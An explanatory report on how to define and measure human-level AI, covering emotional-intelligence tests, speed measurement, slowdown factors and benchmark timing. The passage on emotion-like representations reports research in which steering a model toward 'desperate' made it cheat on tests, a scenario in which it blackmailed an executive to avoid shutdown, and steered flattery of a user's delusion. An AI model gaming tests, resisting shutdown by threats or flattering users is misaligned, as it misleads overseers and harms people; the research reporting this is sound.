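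A model might also have memorized some answers, since the full question lists for at least two of the tests are online. Schlegel and colleagues have some evidence that memorization isn't the whole explanation. They had ChatGPT-4 write new questions, and 467 people took the new and original versions. The two versions were equally difficult, and people's scores on them correlated at 0.46. Writing usable new questions takes more than recall, though a correlation of that size suggests that the versions did not measure exactly the same thing.

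Newer results are less favorable. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 480 items in English and Chinese, scoring emotional knowledge separately from conversation. The best model on the knowledge questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 57 percent right in English. Models had particular trouble with hidden emotions, and none scored above 39 percent on these in English. In one example, a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as immature, and the junior colleague asks whether the senior employee has any specific suggestions. Most models took the reply as a sign of hurt, but the correct label was dislike or dissatisfaction.

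To rank the models on conversation, the study compared their replies in pairs. GPT-5 came second on the knowledge questions, which Lv and colleagues scored for accuracy, when its English and Chinese results are averaged, but it came eighth of nine in English conversation and last in Chinese. Kimi K2, a Chinese model with lower accuracy, ranked first in English conversation and won nearly 99 percent of its comparisons with GPT-5, excluding draws. GPT-5 tended to move on to solutions too quickly. When a woman said her husband had arrived late to their anniversary dinner without a gift, GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then offered structured options. More capable models have come out since, and the ranking compares models only with one another, so it can't show whether any of them would do better than the average person.

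A correct answer on a written test shows that a model can read about a situation and identify the response that experts would recommend or that follows from a theory. It does not show that the model would respond that way in a conversation or recognize the same emotion in a face or a voice, and it is no evidence that the model feels anything. Written tests have a similar limitation for people. Bechara's team reported that E.V.R. solved social problems described to him about as well as healthy people did, even though his decisions in his own life repeatedly went wrong.

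### Emotion-like representations inside models

To answer questions about relief or grief, a model has to represent those concepts somehow, and the representations may also affect what it does. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic investigated this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories in which a character felt one of 171 emotions, and averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for each emotion. They then subtracted the average across all the emotions to get a distinctive pattern for each one. The patterns responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the patterns changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous, even though the rest of the sentence stayed the same.

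The researchers then strengthened or weakened individual patterns while Claude was working, a technique known as steering. In one experiment, Claude had to write code to pass a set of tests that no honest solution could fully pass. It cheated about 5 percent of the time when the researchers steered it away from "desperate" and about 70 percent of the time when they steered it the same distance toward "desperate". On one of these tasks, it cheated 30 percent of the time without steering and every time when they steered it less strongly toward "desperate". In one published example, the steered model's written reasoning showed no obvious sign of desperation that would have warned a reader.

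A stronger push did not always have a larger effect. In another test, the model could threaten to reveal an executive's affair to prevent its own shutdown. Blackmail was most common with a slight push toward anger and declined as the push grew stronger. With a strong push, the model sometimes told the whole company about the affair, so it could no longer use the secret as a threat. Bechara and colleagues similarly argue that emotions can help or disrupt people's decisions, depending on the circumstances.

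Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects "functional emotions" and stress that the term does not imply any subjective experience. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) is more skeptical, pointing out that a model can represent fear because a user or a fictional character is afraid, and that steering may work only because the model uses the concept of fear to predict text. Evidence that an emotion belongs to the model itself would have to track the model's own history and not be fully explained by human writing about emotion. Claude's "desperate" pattern grew stronger as its attempts at a coding problem failed, but it might do the same in a story about a programmer whose attempts were failing, so this result doesn't establish whether the emotion is Claude's own.

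Emotional context alone may have much less effect than steering. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had small open models imagine an emotional scene and then play the Iowa task. On average, the scene made no significant difference to their choices, but anger made some models less sensitive to penalties and sometimes led them to settle on a few decks too early. The two studies used different models, tasks and methods, so it is hard to tell which difference matters most. An imagined scene may lose its influence over a long game, because Sofroniew and colleagues found that the patterns mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text.

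These findings make a ban on emotion in an AI's reasoning very hard to apply. Testers would need access to the system's internal activity and would have to decide whether a functional emotion counts as an emotion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 might fail such a test even if its reasoning were excellent. Judging the results makes more sense. But testers should include some frustrating or impossible tasks, since a model that reasons well in ordinary conditions may cheat under pressure.

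### Which reading to use

The most usable reading excludes emotional skills from the result, whatever happens inside the system. Testers can apply it by looking only at the tasks. They leave out a task if the graded answer is what someone feels or how to deal with that feeling. This excludes the question about Alfonso but keeps the card game and the day of errands. Testers can also keep tasks that involve reasoning about people, such as estimating how many customers will leave after a price rise. Some jobs have to be split. When a manager closes an office, working out the timetable counts but breaking the news to the staff does not.

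Leaving out emotional skills makes the test easier to run, but the resulting date for human-level AI doesn't indicate when machines could do work that depends on social skill, such as counseling or teaching. Occupation-based definitions do include that work. Adding emotional skills to the requirements could only make the date later or leave it unchanged. If the written tests measured all of social skill, the date would probably change very little, because models already do well on them. Requiring models to recognize hidden emotions and handle live conversation could cause a longer delay.

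The forecaster may also miss effects that arrive before human-level reasoning does. A companion chatbot can change people's lives without being able to plan a journey, and its emotional skills can do harm as well as good. Claude politely disagreed with a user who believed that their own paintings predicted the future, but it encouraged the user when Sofroniew and colleagues steered it toward "loving". Forecasters who care about these effects can set a separate milestone for emotional skill, with its own tasks and comparison group.

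## Measuring whether a system works in real time

After choosing the tasks, the comparison group and the required quality, a tester still has to measure speed, because a good test score doesn't show how long the answers took. The measurement should cover the whole time from requesting a piece of work to having a usable version, since a fast answer is little use if someone then spends an hour correcting it.

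### The measuring procedure

The tester first draws a sample of short and long tasks from the agreed list and writes down what counts as an acceptable result for each. Next, people do the tasks against the clock. They should be able to reach the required standard, because the time at which someone gives up doesn't show how long the task takes. For example, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, hires skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and averages only the successful times.

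The slowdown factor also depends on how well the people being timed know the job. METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires have much less background on each task than someone who does similar work every day. Suppose a newcomer needs two hours to repair a program and its regular maintainer needs 30 minutes. An AI that takes one hour has a slowdown factor of 0.5 against the newcomer and 2 against the maintainer.

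Timing people is better than asking them how long they would take. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that a set of tasks from 44 occupations took an average of seven hours of expert work, but it valued the tasks using experts' estimates of the time required.

Timing for the AI starts when it receives the request and stops when the user has an acceptable result. This includes time spent waiting in a queue, thinking, and on failed attempts, as well as any checking and correction by people. If someone would also check a human worker's result, the human time should include that checking. The tester then calculates the slowdown factor for the task.

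For example, suppose a person takes 40 minutes to summarize a contract. An AI writes a summary in three minutes, and a checker spends five minutes on it and rejects it. The AI tries again for three minutes, and the checker accepts the new version after another five. The total is 16 minutes, so the slowdown factor is 16 ÷ 40 = 0.4. A tester who left out the failed attempt and both checks would get 3 ÷ 40 = 0.075.

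If the AI never produces an acceptable result, the task has no slowdown factor, and the tester records a failure. The tester reports the number of failures alongside the times, because an AI that succeeds only on tasks it can do quickly would otherwise look faster than it is.

### Retries and human checking

Checking a model's output can take up most of the time. When OpenAI announced GDPval, it said that leading models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, a slowdown factor of 0.01. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates that an expert's review alone limits GPT-5 to a speedup of 3.6, a factor of at least 0.28. Patwardhan and colleagues' own figure, which also includes the time the expert spends redoing work that fails the review, is a speedup of 1.12 to 1.39, or a factor between 0.72 and 0.89.

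All of these factors are below 1, but they measure different things. The last one describes an expert with an AI assistant, who spends much of the time on tasks the AI failed to do. Under the four-part definition, those tasks are failures. The factor of 0.28 is closer to what a user experiences when the AI succeeds, although it leaves out the time the model takes.

If a task takes *H* minutes by hand, and a user of the AI spends *P* minutes describing it, *L* minutes waiting and *V* minutes checking the result, the AI can speed up the task by a factor of at most *H*/(*P* + *L* + *V*). For example, if a report takes two hours to write by hand and 30 minutes to describe and check, a model that wrote it perfectly and instantly would still make the work only four times faster.

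This gives users a reason to skip checking. Lijo imagines two analysts who use the same AI for a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, is satisfied with it and finishes in six minutes. The slowdown factors are 0.38 and 0.07, but the six-minute brief contains two errors and should not count as acceptable.

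To catch such cases, someone else should audit a sample of finished work from both the people and the AI, without knowing who produced it. Lijo tested what happens when a checker is too trusting by having an AI review briefs drafted by another AI. When he told the reviewer that the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when given the true error rate. The experiment involved one AI model, so it doesn't show how often people make the same mistake.

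It also helps to have both a person and the AI do every task. In an earlier METR experiment, experienced programmers did 246 tasks, each either with or without AI tools from early 2025, and took 19 percent longer with the tools. Because the programmers did each task only one way, Lijo, who reanalyzed the results, could establish only that the tools had saved time on between 3 and 82 percent of the tasks. A tester comparing an AI with people can avoid this uncertainty, because the AI can do a task without affecting the person's attempt at it.

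### Why a single average misleads

An AI can be much faster than people at one kind of work and much slower at another. Suppose it is 100 times faster at writing and 10 times slower at using a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard:

| Task | Person | AI | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a report | 100 minutes | 1 minute | 0.01 |
| Filling in online forms | 10 minutes | 100 minutes | 10 |
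| Both tasks | 110 minutes | 101 minutes | 0.92 |

The two slowdown factors, 0.01 and 10, have a mean of about 5, so the AI seems five times slower than a person. If the tester averages the speedups, 100 and 0.1, the AI seems 50 times faster. The geometric mean of the slowdown factors, the square root of 0.01 × 10, is about 0.32, which makes the AI seem about three times faster. Comparing total times makes it seem 8 percent faster. All four calculations are correct, but none shows how long the AI takes on either task.

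Lijo recommends comparing total times because managers want to know how many hours they will save. This makes sense when the tasks belong to one job and only the finished job matters. But the result depends on the mix of tasks. If the report were short enough for a person to write in 20 minutes, the person would need 30 minutes for both tasks and the AI just over 100, about 3.3 times as long. And someone who only wants the forms filled in still waits 100 minutes.

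A tester should therefore publish the slowdown factor for each kind of task and the share of tasks on which it is 1 or less. In this example, the AI works in real time on half of the tasks.

### Matching a person's time and meeting a deadline

The definition allows two tests of whether an AI works in real time, and an AI can pass one and fail the other. A matching test compares the time the AI takes with the time a person takes, and a deadline test compares it with the time available before the situation changes.

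Comparing an AI's speed with a person's doesn't show whether the AI will meet a deadline. Suppose a letter has to be translated by tomorrow. A person would need an hour and the AI needs three, so the AI has a slowdown factor of 3 but easily meets the deadline. Now suppose a car will hit an obstacle unless it starts braking within one second. A driver would take 1.5 seconds to react and the AI takes 1.2, so the AI is faster than the driver but the car still crashes.

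The tester should decide in advance which test applies to each task. A deadline test suits driving, games and conversation, where a late answer may be useless. It is much less informative for the letter, because a system could be many times slower than a person and still finish by tomorrow. Matching is the better test for tasks like that and for those with no deadline.

A system's average response time is a poor guide to whether it will meet deadlines. An AI that responds in half a second 19 times out of 20, and in five seconds otherwise, averages about 0.7 seconds but misses a one-second deadline once in every 20 attempts. People miss deadlines too, so a fair test compares the share of deadlines the AI meets with the share an average person meets.

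Conversation has a less strict time limit. If a reply comes four seconds late, the other speaker can still use it, but may already have repeated the question or changed the subject. A tester could measure the silence before each reply and count how often the AI interrupts, then compare both with the same measurements from a conversation between two people.

### Timed work on computers

AI was clearly slow at using computers in 2025. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) report in *OSWorld-Human* that an agent (an AI that carries out a task in many steps) took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs. They estimate that someone with basic computer skills would need less than 30 seconds, a slowdown factor of more than 24.

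To find out where AI agents spend their time, researchers ran two of them on 39 tasks from OSWorld, a collection of jobs in ordinary desktop programs. One task was to create a user account with access to a single folder. Agent S2 took 50 steps and more than 40 minutes, and GTA1 took nearly twice as long. Most of the time went on calls to large AI models, which planned each step and judged the results, and very little went on moving the mouse and typing. Later steps could take three times as long as early ones, because the agent sent the model a growing record of everything it had done.

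Unnecessary steps made the problem worse. Abhyankar and colleagues worked out a minimal sequence of actions for each of the 369 OSWorld tasks and compared these with published runs of 16 agents. Even the best agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times more steps than necessary.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents took 88.3 percent less time than human workers on tasks that both completed successfully, a slowdown factor of about 0.12. The agents also took 96.4 percent fewer actions, which may explain much of the difference from OSWorld. But the comparison leaves out tasks the agents failed, so it doesn't measure how long a user would wait for help with an average task.

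Newer agents are much quicker on OSWorld. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran agents on the same virtual machines so that differences in equipment would not affect their times. They timed each task from when the agent received its instructions until it finished or reached a limit. Over five runs of a 50-task sample, GPT-6 Astra on its low thinking setting averaged 89.5 seconds per task and scored 90.8 percent. The human reference score for OSWorld is 72.4 percent.

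This is probably close to real time, and may be faster. Abhyankar and colleagues thought that a human expert might need a couple of minutes for such tasks. Compared with two minutes, 89.5 seconds is a slowdown factor of 0.75. However, the two minutes is a rough estimate, not a measurement on the same 50 tasks. The time recorded in cua-speedrun also excludes checking the result. If a user spent 40 seconds checking that the agent had changed the right file, the factor would rise to 1.08.

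Two agents with the same score can differ greatly in speed. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with publicly available weights, matched the score of GPT-6 Astra on its high setting but took 4.4 times as long per task. A test of whether agents match average human reasoning in real time could pass one and fail the other, even though their work is equally good.

One good reason to time the whole task is that speeding up one part of a system doesn't necessarily make the task faster. When Aggarwal and colleagues sped up the link between GPT-6 Astra and the computer, the time for actions and screenshots fell from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3, but the average task took longer, at 99 seconds. The agent sometimes received a screenshot before a menu had opened, so it had to look again.

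Counting actions has a similar weakness, because it leaves out the time an agent spends thinking before each action, which may be long. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra took 51.7 percent fewer actions per level than people on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments. Astra would still be slower overall if it took more than about twice as long per action as a person did.

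### How thinking trades speed for accuracy

A language model produces its output one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Many models write out a long line of reasoning before answering. At 100 tokens a second, a 200-token answer takes two seconds. If the model writes 6,000 tokens of reasoning first, the user waits 62 seconds. For a question that takes a person 30 seconds, the added reasoning raises the slowdown factor from 0.07 to 2.1.

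The extra reasoning may be worth the wait, because it lets a model try several approaches and notice mistakes. Users can often choose how much of it they want. Aggarwal and colleagues compared different settings on OSWorld and on OSWorld 2.0, which has longer tasks:

| Model and benchmark | Thinking setting | Score | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, OSWorld | Low | 90.8% | 90 seconds |
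| GPT-6 Astra, OSWorld | Extra high | 91.6% | 127 seconds |
| GPT-6 Astra, OSWorld 2.0 | High | 75.0% | 914 seconds |
| GPT-6 Astra, OSWorld 2.0 | Extra high | 76.9% | 1,237 seconds |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, OSWorld | Low | 91.6% | 127 seconds |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, OSWorld | Medium | 91.6% | 250 seconds |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, OSWorld | Low | 33.6% | 492 seconds |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, OSWorld | Medium | 57.6% | 268 seconds |

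GPT-6 Astra took much more time to gain a little accuracy. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score on OSWorld did not improve with more thinking, but on the longer tasks the same change raised its score from 35.3 to 59.9 percent. Going from medium to high thinking then added only 0.2 points and took 49 percent more time.

Gemini 3 Flash Preview was faster when it thought more. On the low thinking setting, it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text with key combinations, and needed an average of 56 steps, compared with 32.5 on the medium setting. More thinking can therefore save time if it prevents enough mistakes.

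A tester has to take the score and the time from the same runs, because the setting affects both. Otherwise, a developer could report the accuracy of a version that takes 20 minutes to answer together with the speed of one that answers at once, even though no single version of the system achieved both.

### Games that don't wait

In most tests of AI, nothing changes while the model is thinking. Games can test how well a model does when things keep changing. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) had models play ten games, most from the 1990s, by looking at the screen and choosing which buttons to press. The best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7, completed an average of 0.48 percent of each game. The scene had often changed so much by the time a model responded that its choice no longer made sense.

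Zhang and colleagues also made a version that pauses while the model thinks, on which the best score was 1.6 percent. In the full test, both leading models completed 4.8 percent of *Kirby's Dream Land* and reached no checkpoint in the other nine games, for an average of 0.48 percent. But the paused test set has only three games. A model that did equally well on *Kirby* with pauses and scored zero on the other two would average exactly 1.6 percent, so the difference could come entirely from the shorter list. The models did badly even with unlimited time, so slowness was not their only problem.

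A cleaner comparison changes only the speed of the game. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) did this with three games: crossing a busy road, steering a snake toward apples, and cooking with a partner. It measured time in tokens so that the results would not depend on the computer. The game moved on after the model had produced a fixed number of tokens, even if the model had not chosen an action. In that case, the snake kept going in the same direction and the cook stood still.

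Wen and colleagues used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to build a planning agent, which had no limit on how long it could think, and a reactive agent, which had to choose an action at every step. With 32,000 tokens per step, the planning agent scored 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 4,000, it scored 0.05, because it was carrying out plans for a situation that no longer existed. The reactive agent kept up at every speed, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became more difficult; for example, it would go for the nearest apple and trap itself.

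Running both kinds of thinking at once worked better. In a system called AgileThinker, one model planned continuously while another read the unfinished plan and chose an action before each deadline. Its score fell from 0.90 to 0.58 as the games sped up, and from 0.88 to 0.50 as they got harder.

Even the fastest of these games was slow by human standards. At 100 tokens a second, 4,000 tokens take 40 seconds, which is longer than most people need to decide which way to turn a snake. The experiment shows how time pressure affects different designs, but a good score would not establish that an agent could play at ordinary speed.

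Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, used much shorter deadlines, from 400 tokens per step down to 50, or from four seconds to half a second at 100 tokens a second. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to play versions of the video games Snake and Frogger. After training in games that waited for its move, the model lost at least 97 percent of its reward at the shortest deadline.

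Different training prevented most of this loss. At 50 tokens per step, the model trained on games that waited for its moves scored 0.02 in Snake. Training it on games that kept moving while it thought raised the score to 0.55. It scored 0.60 when it could also see changes in the game while thinking, and 0.85 when training began with long deadlines and then shortened them. The model trained with the full method scored 0.60 on a Snake task it had not practiced, so some of the improvement was specific to the training tasks.

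The model generated tokens at a constant rate because time was measured in tokens. It met more deadlines because it had learned when to stop reasoning. A version that only output actions was unaffected by the deadlines but generally did poorly. Models trained to reason under time pressure matched or beat it even at the fastest setting. These results come from one small model and two simple games, so they are weak evidence about larger systems or about driving, where a wrong move does far more harm.

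### Equal time limits

A tester can give people and AI systems the same amount of time, rather than waiting for both to finish, and compare the quality of their work. METR did this in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research engineering tasks. Human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. When experts and AI agents each had two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

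The agents could write and test ideas much faster, but the experts made better use of additional time. The AI would have ranked far above people in a test with only the two-hour limit and far below them in a test with only the 32-hour limit. Those agents are now two years old and their scores are out of date, but the design is still useful for open-ended work, which has no obvious end point. Richard Ngo's idea of a t-AGI, an AI that outperforms most experts who are given time *t* for each task, also depends on the time limit.

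### Why METR's time horizon does not measure speed

METR is better known for measuring time horizons. An AI's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the AI will succeed half the time. People can easily mistake this for a measurement of speed. METR times people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records which tasks the AI completes. It then fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time, and finds the time at which that chance is 50 percent. For GPT-5, this was about two hours and 17 minutes.

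The human time measures a task's difficulty. Suppose two agents succeed on exactly the same tasks, and on a two-hour task one takes 12 minutes while the other takes 20 hours. Their slowdown factors are 0.1 and 10, but they have the same two-hour time horizon. METR limits the time and tokens for each run, so speed affects the result only if an agent is slow enough to run out and fail.

A longer horizon also doesn't mean an AI works for longer. An AI could finish a task that takes a person 16 hours in one hour or in a week. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and need to look up fewer things. It doesn't publish exact times because these vary with the company running the model and the agent's setup. The comparison covers only tasks the agents completed successfully, as does the comparison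 of office work in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*

The horizon can still help a tester choose tasks for a speed test. There is little point in timing an AI on tasks it almost always fails, so the tester could first use the horizon to find tasks the AI has a good chance of completing, then time it on those.

### Speed in the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues

Some definitions include speed as one ability among several. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their framework comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's scores on different mental tests vary together. It has ten abilities, each worth 10 percent of the total:

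| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

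The speed score consists of ten simple tests worth one point each. They cover searching text or images, comparing items, reading, writing, arithmetic, two kinds of reaction time, noticing small differences, judging which of two things is larger or comes first, and moving a mouse pointer. In one writing test, the AI copies as much of a passage as it can in 60 seconds. In a pointer test, it draws as many rough circles as it can in 30 seconds. The AI earns the point for each test if it does at least as well as the average well-educated adult.

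A real-time test should count needless delays against the AI, because the user has to wait whether or not the thinking was necessary. If a model spends a minute thinking before saying whether 5.11 or 5.9 is larger, that minute is part of its response time.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both earned three points for speed, all from the reading, writing and arithmetic tests, and none from the other seven tests, even though GPT-5's total score was more than double GPT-4's. Hendrycks and colleagues note that GPT-5 processes images and sound slowly and often takes a long time to answer in its thinking mode. GPT-5 also earned only two of the three points for voice. It probably missed the one for conversation without long delays or excessive interruptions, since the other two are awarded together for natural-sounding speech.

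A system that took a week to answer each question could still score 82 percent, far above GPT-5, if it were perfect at everything that doesn't depend on speed. Speed itself makes up only 10 percent of the total, and a few tests under other headings also depend on it. Producing words and ideas fluently is worth six points, and conversation and visual scanning are worth one each.

Such a system would not count as AGI in this framework, which reserves the term for a score of 100 percent. But a lower total can mislead people who use it to judge how close a system is to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this themselves, giving the example of an AI that scores 90 percent but can't store new memories. They recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

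The speed tests also leave out most of what real time means in the four-part definition. They measure how quickly an AI does simple things, but the definition covers reasoning and problem solving of every length. A model could pass all ten tests and still take two days to plan a trip that a person could plan in an evening. Under the framework, some tests can also use throughput instead of latency, so a system that makes its user wait before it starts but then produces text quickly might still earn a point.

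Hendrycks and colleagues' website gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models would probably do better, at least at using a mouse pointer, since GPT-6 Astra can complete an average OSWorld task in a minute and a half. To find out, a tester would have to run the ten speed tests on a 2026 model and time well-educated adults on the same items.

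## Working out how long slow running delays usefulness

A system that reasons as well as the average person but much more slowly fails the four-part definition only until it runs fast enough. That could take a year or several decades, depending on its slowdown factor and how quickly engineers can reduce it.

### What slowness costs

With a slowdown factor of 1,000, a reply that takes a person 5 seconds takes the AI 5,000 seconds, or 83 minutes. A task that takes a person 8 hours takes the AI 8,000 hours, or 333 days. If that task were a Christmas staffing plan that a shop requested in mid-November, the shop would receive it the following October, months after the Christmas it was for.

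Delays add up when a task requires back-and-forth with a person. If planning a vacation takes 20 short replies from the AI, producing them takes 100 seconds in total at human speed. An AI running 1,000 times slower would need nearly 28 hours, and some of its replies will arrive while the user is asleep.

People also discover mistakes later. If an employee misunderstands the instructions for an 8-hour report, the manager finds out by the end of the day. With the slow AI, the manager finds out after 333 days and may wait as long again for a corrected version. Checking an early draft helps, but the first tenth of the work still takes 33 days.

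Developers have the same problem when they test and improve the system. Suppose each round of testing uses tasks that take a person 30 minutes, and the developers have enough copies of the system to run all the tasks at once. Ten rounds, each testing a change suggested by the round before, take 5 hours at human speed and 208 days if the system runs 1,000 times slower.

Learning by trial and error slows down too. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, point out that the game-playing program AlphaZero played 44 million games in 9 hours. At a thousandth of the speed, the same training would have taken more than a year. They contrast this with self-driving cars, which have to learn partly on real roads. By 2023, Waymo had been working on self-driving cars for 14 years.

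### The delay formula

Let *k* be the slowdown factor today, and let *g* be the factor by which the AI's speed on the same task rises each year. After *t* years the slowdown factor is *k*/*g*^*t*. The AI reaches real time when this falls to 1, so *g*^*t* = *k*. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

years until real time = ln(*k*) ÷ ln(*g*)

If speed doubles every two years, *g* is the square root of 2, or about 1.41. For a slowdown factor of 1,000, the delay is then 6.91 ÷ 0.347, or about 20 years. Faster improvement shortens it a great deal:

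| Slowdown factor today | Speed doubles every two years | Speed triples every year | Speed rises tenfold every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.6 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 100 | 13.3 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 19.9 years | 6.3 years | 3 years |
| 1,000,000 | 39.9 years | 12.6 years | 6 years |

A forecaster can use a rough estimate of the slowdown factor *k* but needs an accurate estimate of the rate of improvement *g*. If *k* is 2,000 instead of 1,000, the delay grows by two years at the slowest rate of improvement and by less than four months at the fastest. Using the wrong rate can change the estimated delay from 3 years to 20.

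Some users don't need an AI to work in real time. If a user can accept an AI that takes *m* times as long as a person, the delay is ln(*k*/*m*) ÷ ln(*g*). Someone who needs a translation by this time tomorrow that would take a person an hour can accept a factor of 24. If speed triples every year, an AI with a slowdown factor of 1,000 could meet that deadline after 3.4 years, compared with 6.3 years to reach real time.

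When speed is rising quickly, postponing a long task can make it finish sooner. Suppose speed rises tenfold a year and a task would take 333 days if it started now. A user who waits 118 days and starts on the faster system needs only 158 more days, and finishes 57 days sooner. Waiting helps only if the task can't move to a faster system partway through. If speed only triples each year, waiting saves almost no time.

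### How quickly AI is speeding up

*g* should be estimated from the time AI takes to do the same work to the same standard. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, charts minutes per task for models at fixed levels of ability in *AI Trends*. Comparing each year's best model with the previous year's is less exact, because the newer model usually also does better work.

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, makes a comparison of the second kind. In simulations of an offline version of OSWorld 2.0, Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6 percent. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took roughly 75 minutes and scored 65.7 percent. Aggarwal and colleagues recorded much shorter times for Astra with a different setup, so the ratio between the two models' times, about 1.9, is more useful than the times themselves. If OpenAI achieved a speedup of that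 size once a year, an AI with a slowdown factor of 1,000 would reach real time in 11 years, or in five and a half if it did so twice a year.

Generation speed, in tokens per second, is easier to measure. *TraceLab* (2026) analyzed records of people using coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex. After its first token, Codex typically produced about 74 tokens a second with about 12,000 tokens in its context, and about 55 with 185,000. An agent therefore tends to slow down as its record of a task gets longer. The technology blogger Martin Alderson expected new memory chips alone to at least double generation speed, and thought very good models might exceed 500 tokens a second in 2027.

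But faster generation doesn't guarantee a faster answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *State of AI*, models that reason before answering used roughly ten times as many tokens per question in 2025, and agents made roughly 20 times as many requests per use. If generation speed doubles while a model writes ten times as much, the user waits five times as long.

A third measure is how much an AI achieves in a fixed time. *EdgeBench* (2026) let agents work on 18 tasks for two hours and recorded how much their results improved. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, improved its results about eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, released 221 days earlier. Across the leading models, the improvement doubled about every three months, or 16-fold a year. A larger share of the newer models' attempts beat their previous best, so the gain did not come only from making more attempts. The 16-fold figure doesn't belong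 in the formula, because getting better results in two hours is different from getting the same results in a sixteenth of the time.

The Astra comparison is the closest of these to what the formula needs. It fits speed doubling or tripling each year better than speed rising tenfold each year, although two models are weak evidence of a trend.

### Why a lower price is not a higher speed

Prices have fallen much faster than waiting times. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated what it cost to reach a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming. Among the models offering the best value, that cost fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and that prices for other milestones fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year.

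None of these numbers should go in the delay formula, because a provider can lower its price by making each user wait longer. Suppose a chip costs $3 an hour to run. If it serves one user at 100 tokens a second, it produces 360,000 tokens an hour, at $8.33 per million. If it serves 50 users at once, each might get only 40 tokens a second, but the chip produces 7.2 million tokens an hour, at $0.42 per million. The price falls by a factor of 20, and everyone waits two and a half times as long. Gundlach and colleagues used the cheapest provider for each model partly to deal with this trade-off, so their results describe what customers pay if they are willing to wait.

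Customers pay more for faster responses. OpenAI offers Astra at up to twice the normal speed for twice the price. In February 2026, the programmer Simon Willison listed prices for Anthropic's fast mode at six times the standard rate.

Growth in computing capacity has the same limitation. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. This higher throughput lets more people use agents, but it doesn't make any one agent faster unless users had been waiting in a queue. Queues could still get longer, since Epoch AI has estimated that demand is growing roughly tenfold a year.

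Even the fall in prices has become less steady. YipitData, a firm that sells market data, found that the average price customers paid per token fell 39 percent in the second half of 2025 but only 6 percent in the first part of 2026. According to the technology vendor Everpure, OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 and $10 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Astra costs $50 for the same number. These prices are for different models, so the price of any fixed level of ability may still be falling.

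### Why more machines may not shorten a task

If one machine is 1,000 times too slow, an obvious solution is to use 1,000 machines. This works only if the task divides into parts that can run at the same time. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967, and engineers now call it Amdahl's law. If a share *q* of the work has to run in sequence, *n* machines speed up the task by:

speedup = 1 ÷ (*q* + (1 − *q*)/*n*)

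As *n* grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and the speedup approaches 1/*q*. A 10-hour computation with 1 hour of sequential work can never take less than 1 hour. For an AI that starts with a slowdown factor of 1,000, even a small sequential share is a serious obstacle:

| Share that must run in sequence | Speedup from 1,000 machines | Slowdown factor that remains | Slowdown factor with unlimited machines |
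|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9 | 101 | 100 |
| 1% | 91 | 11 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 2 | 1 |

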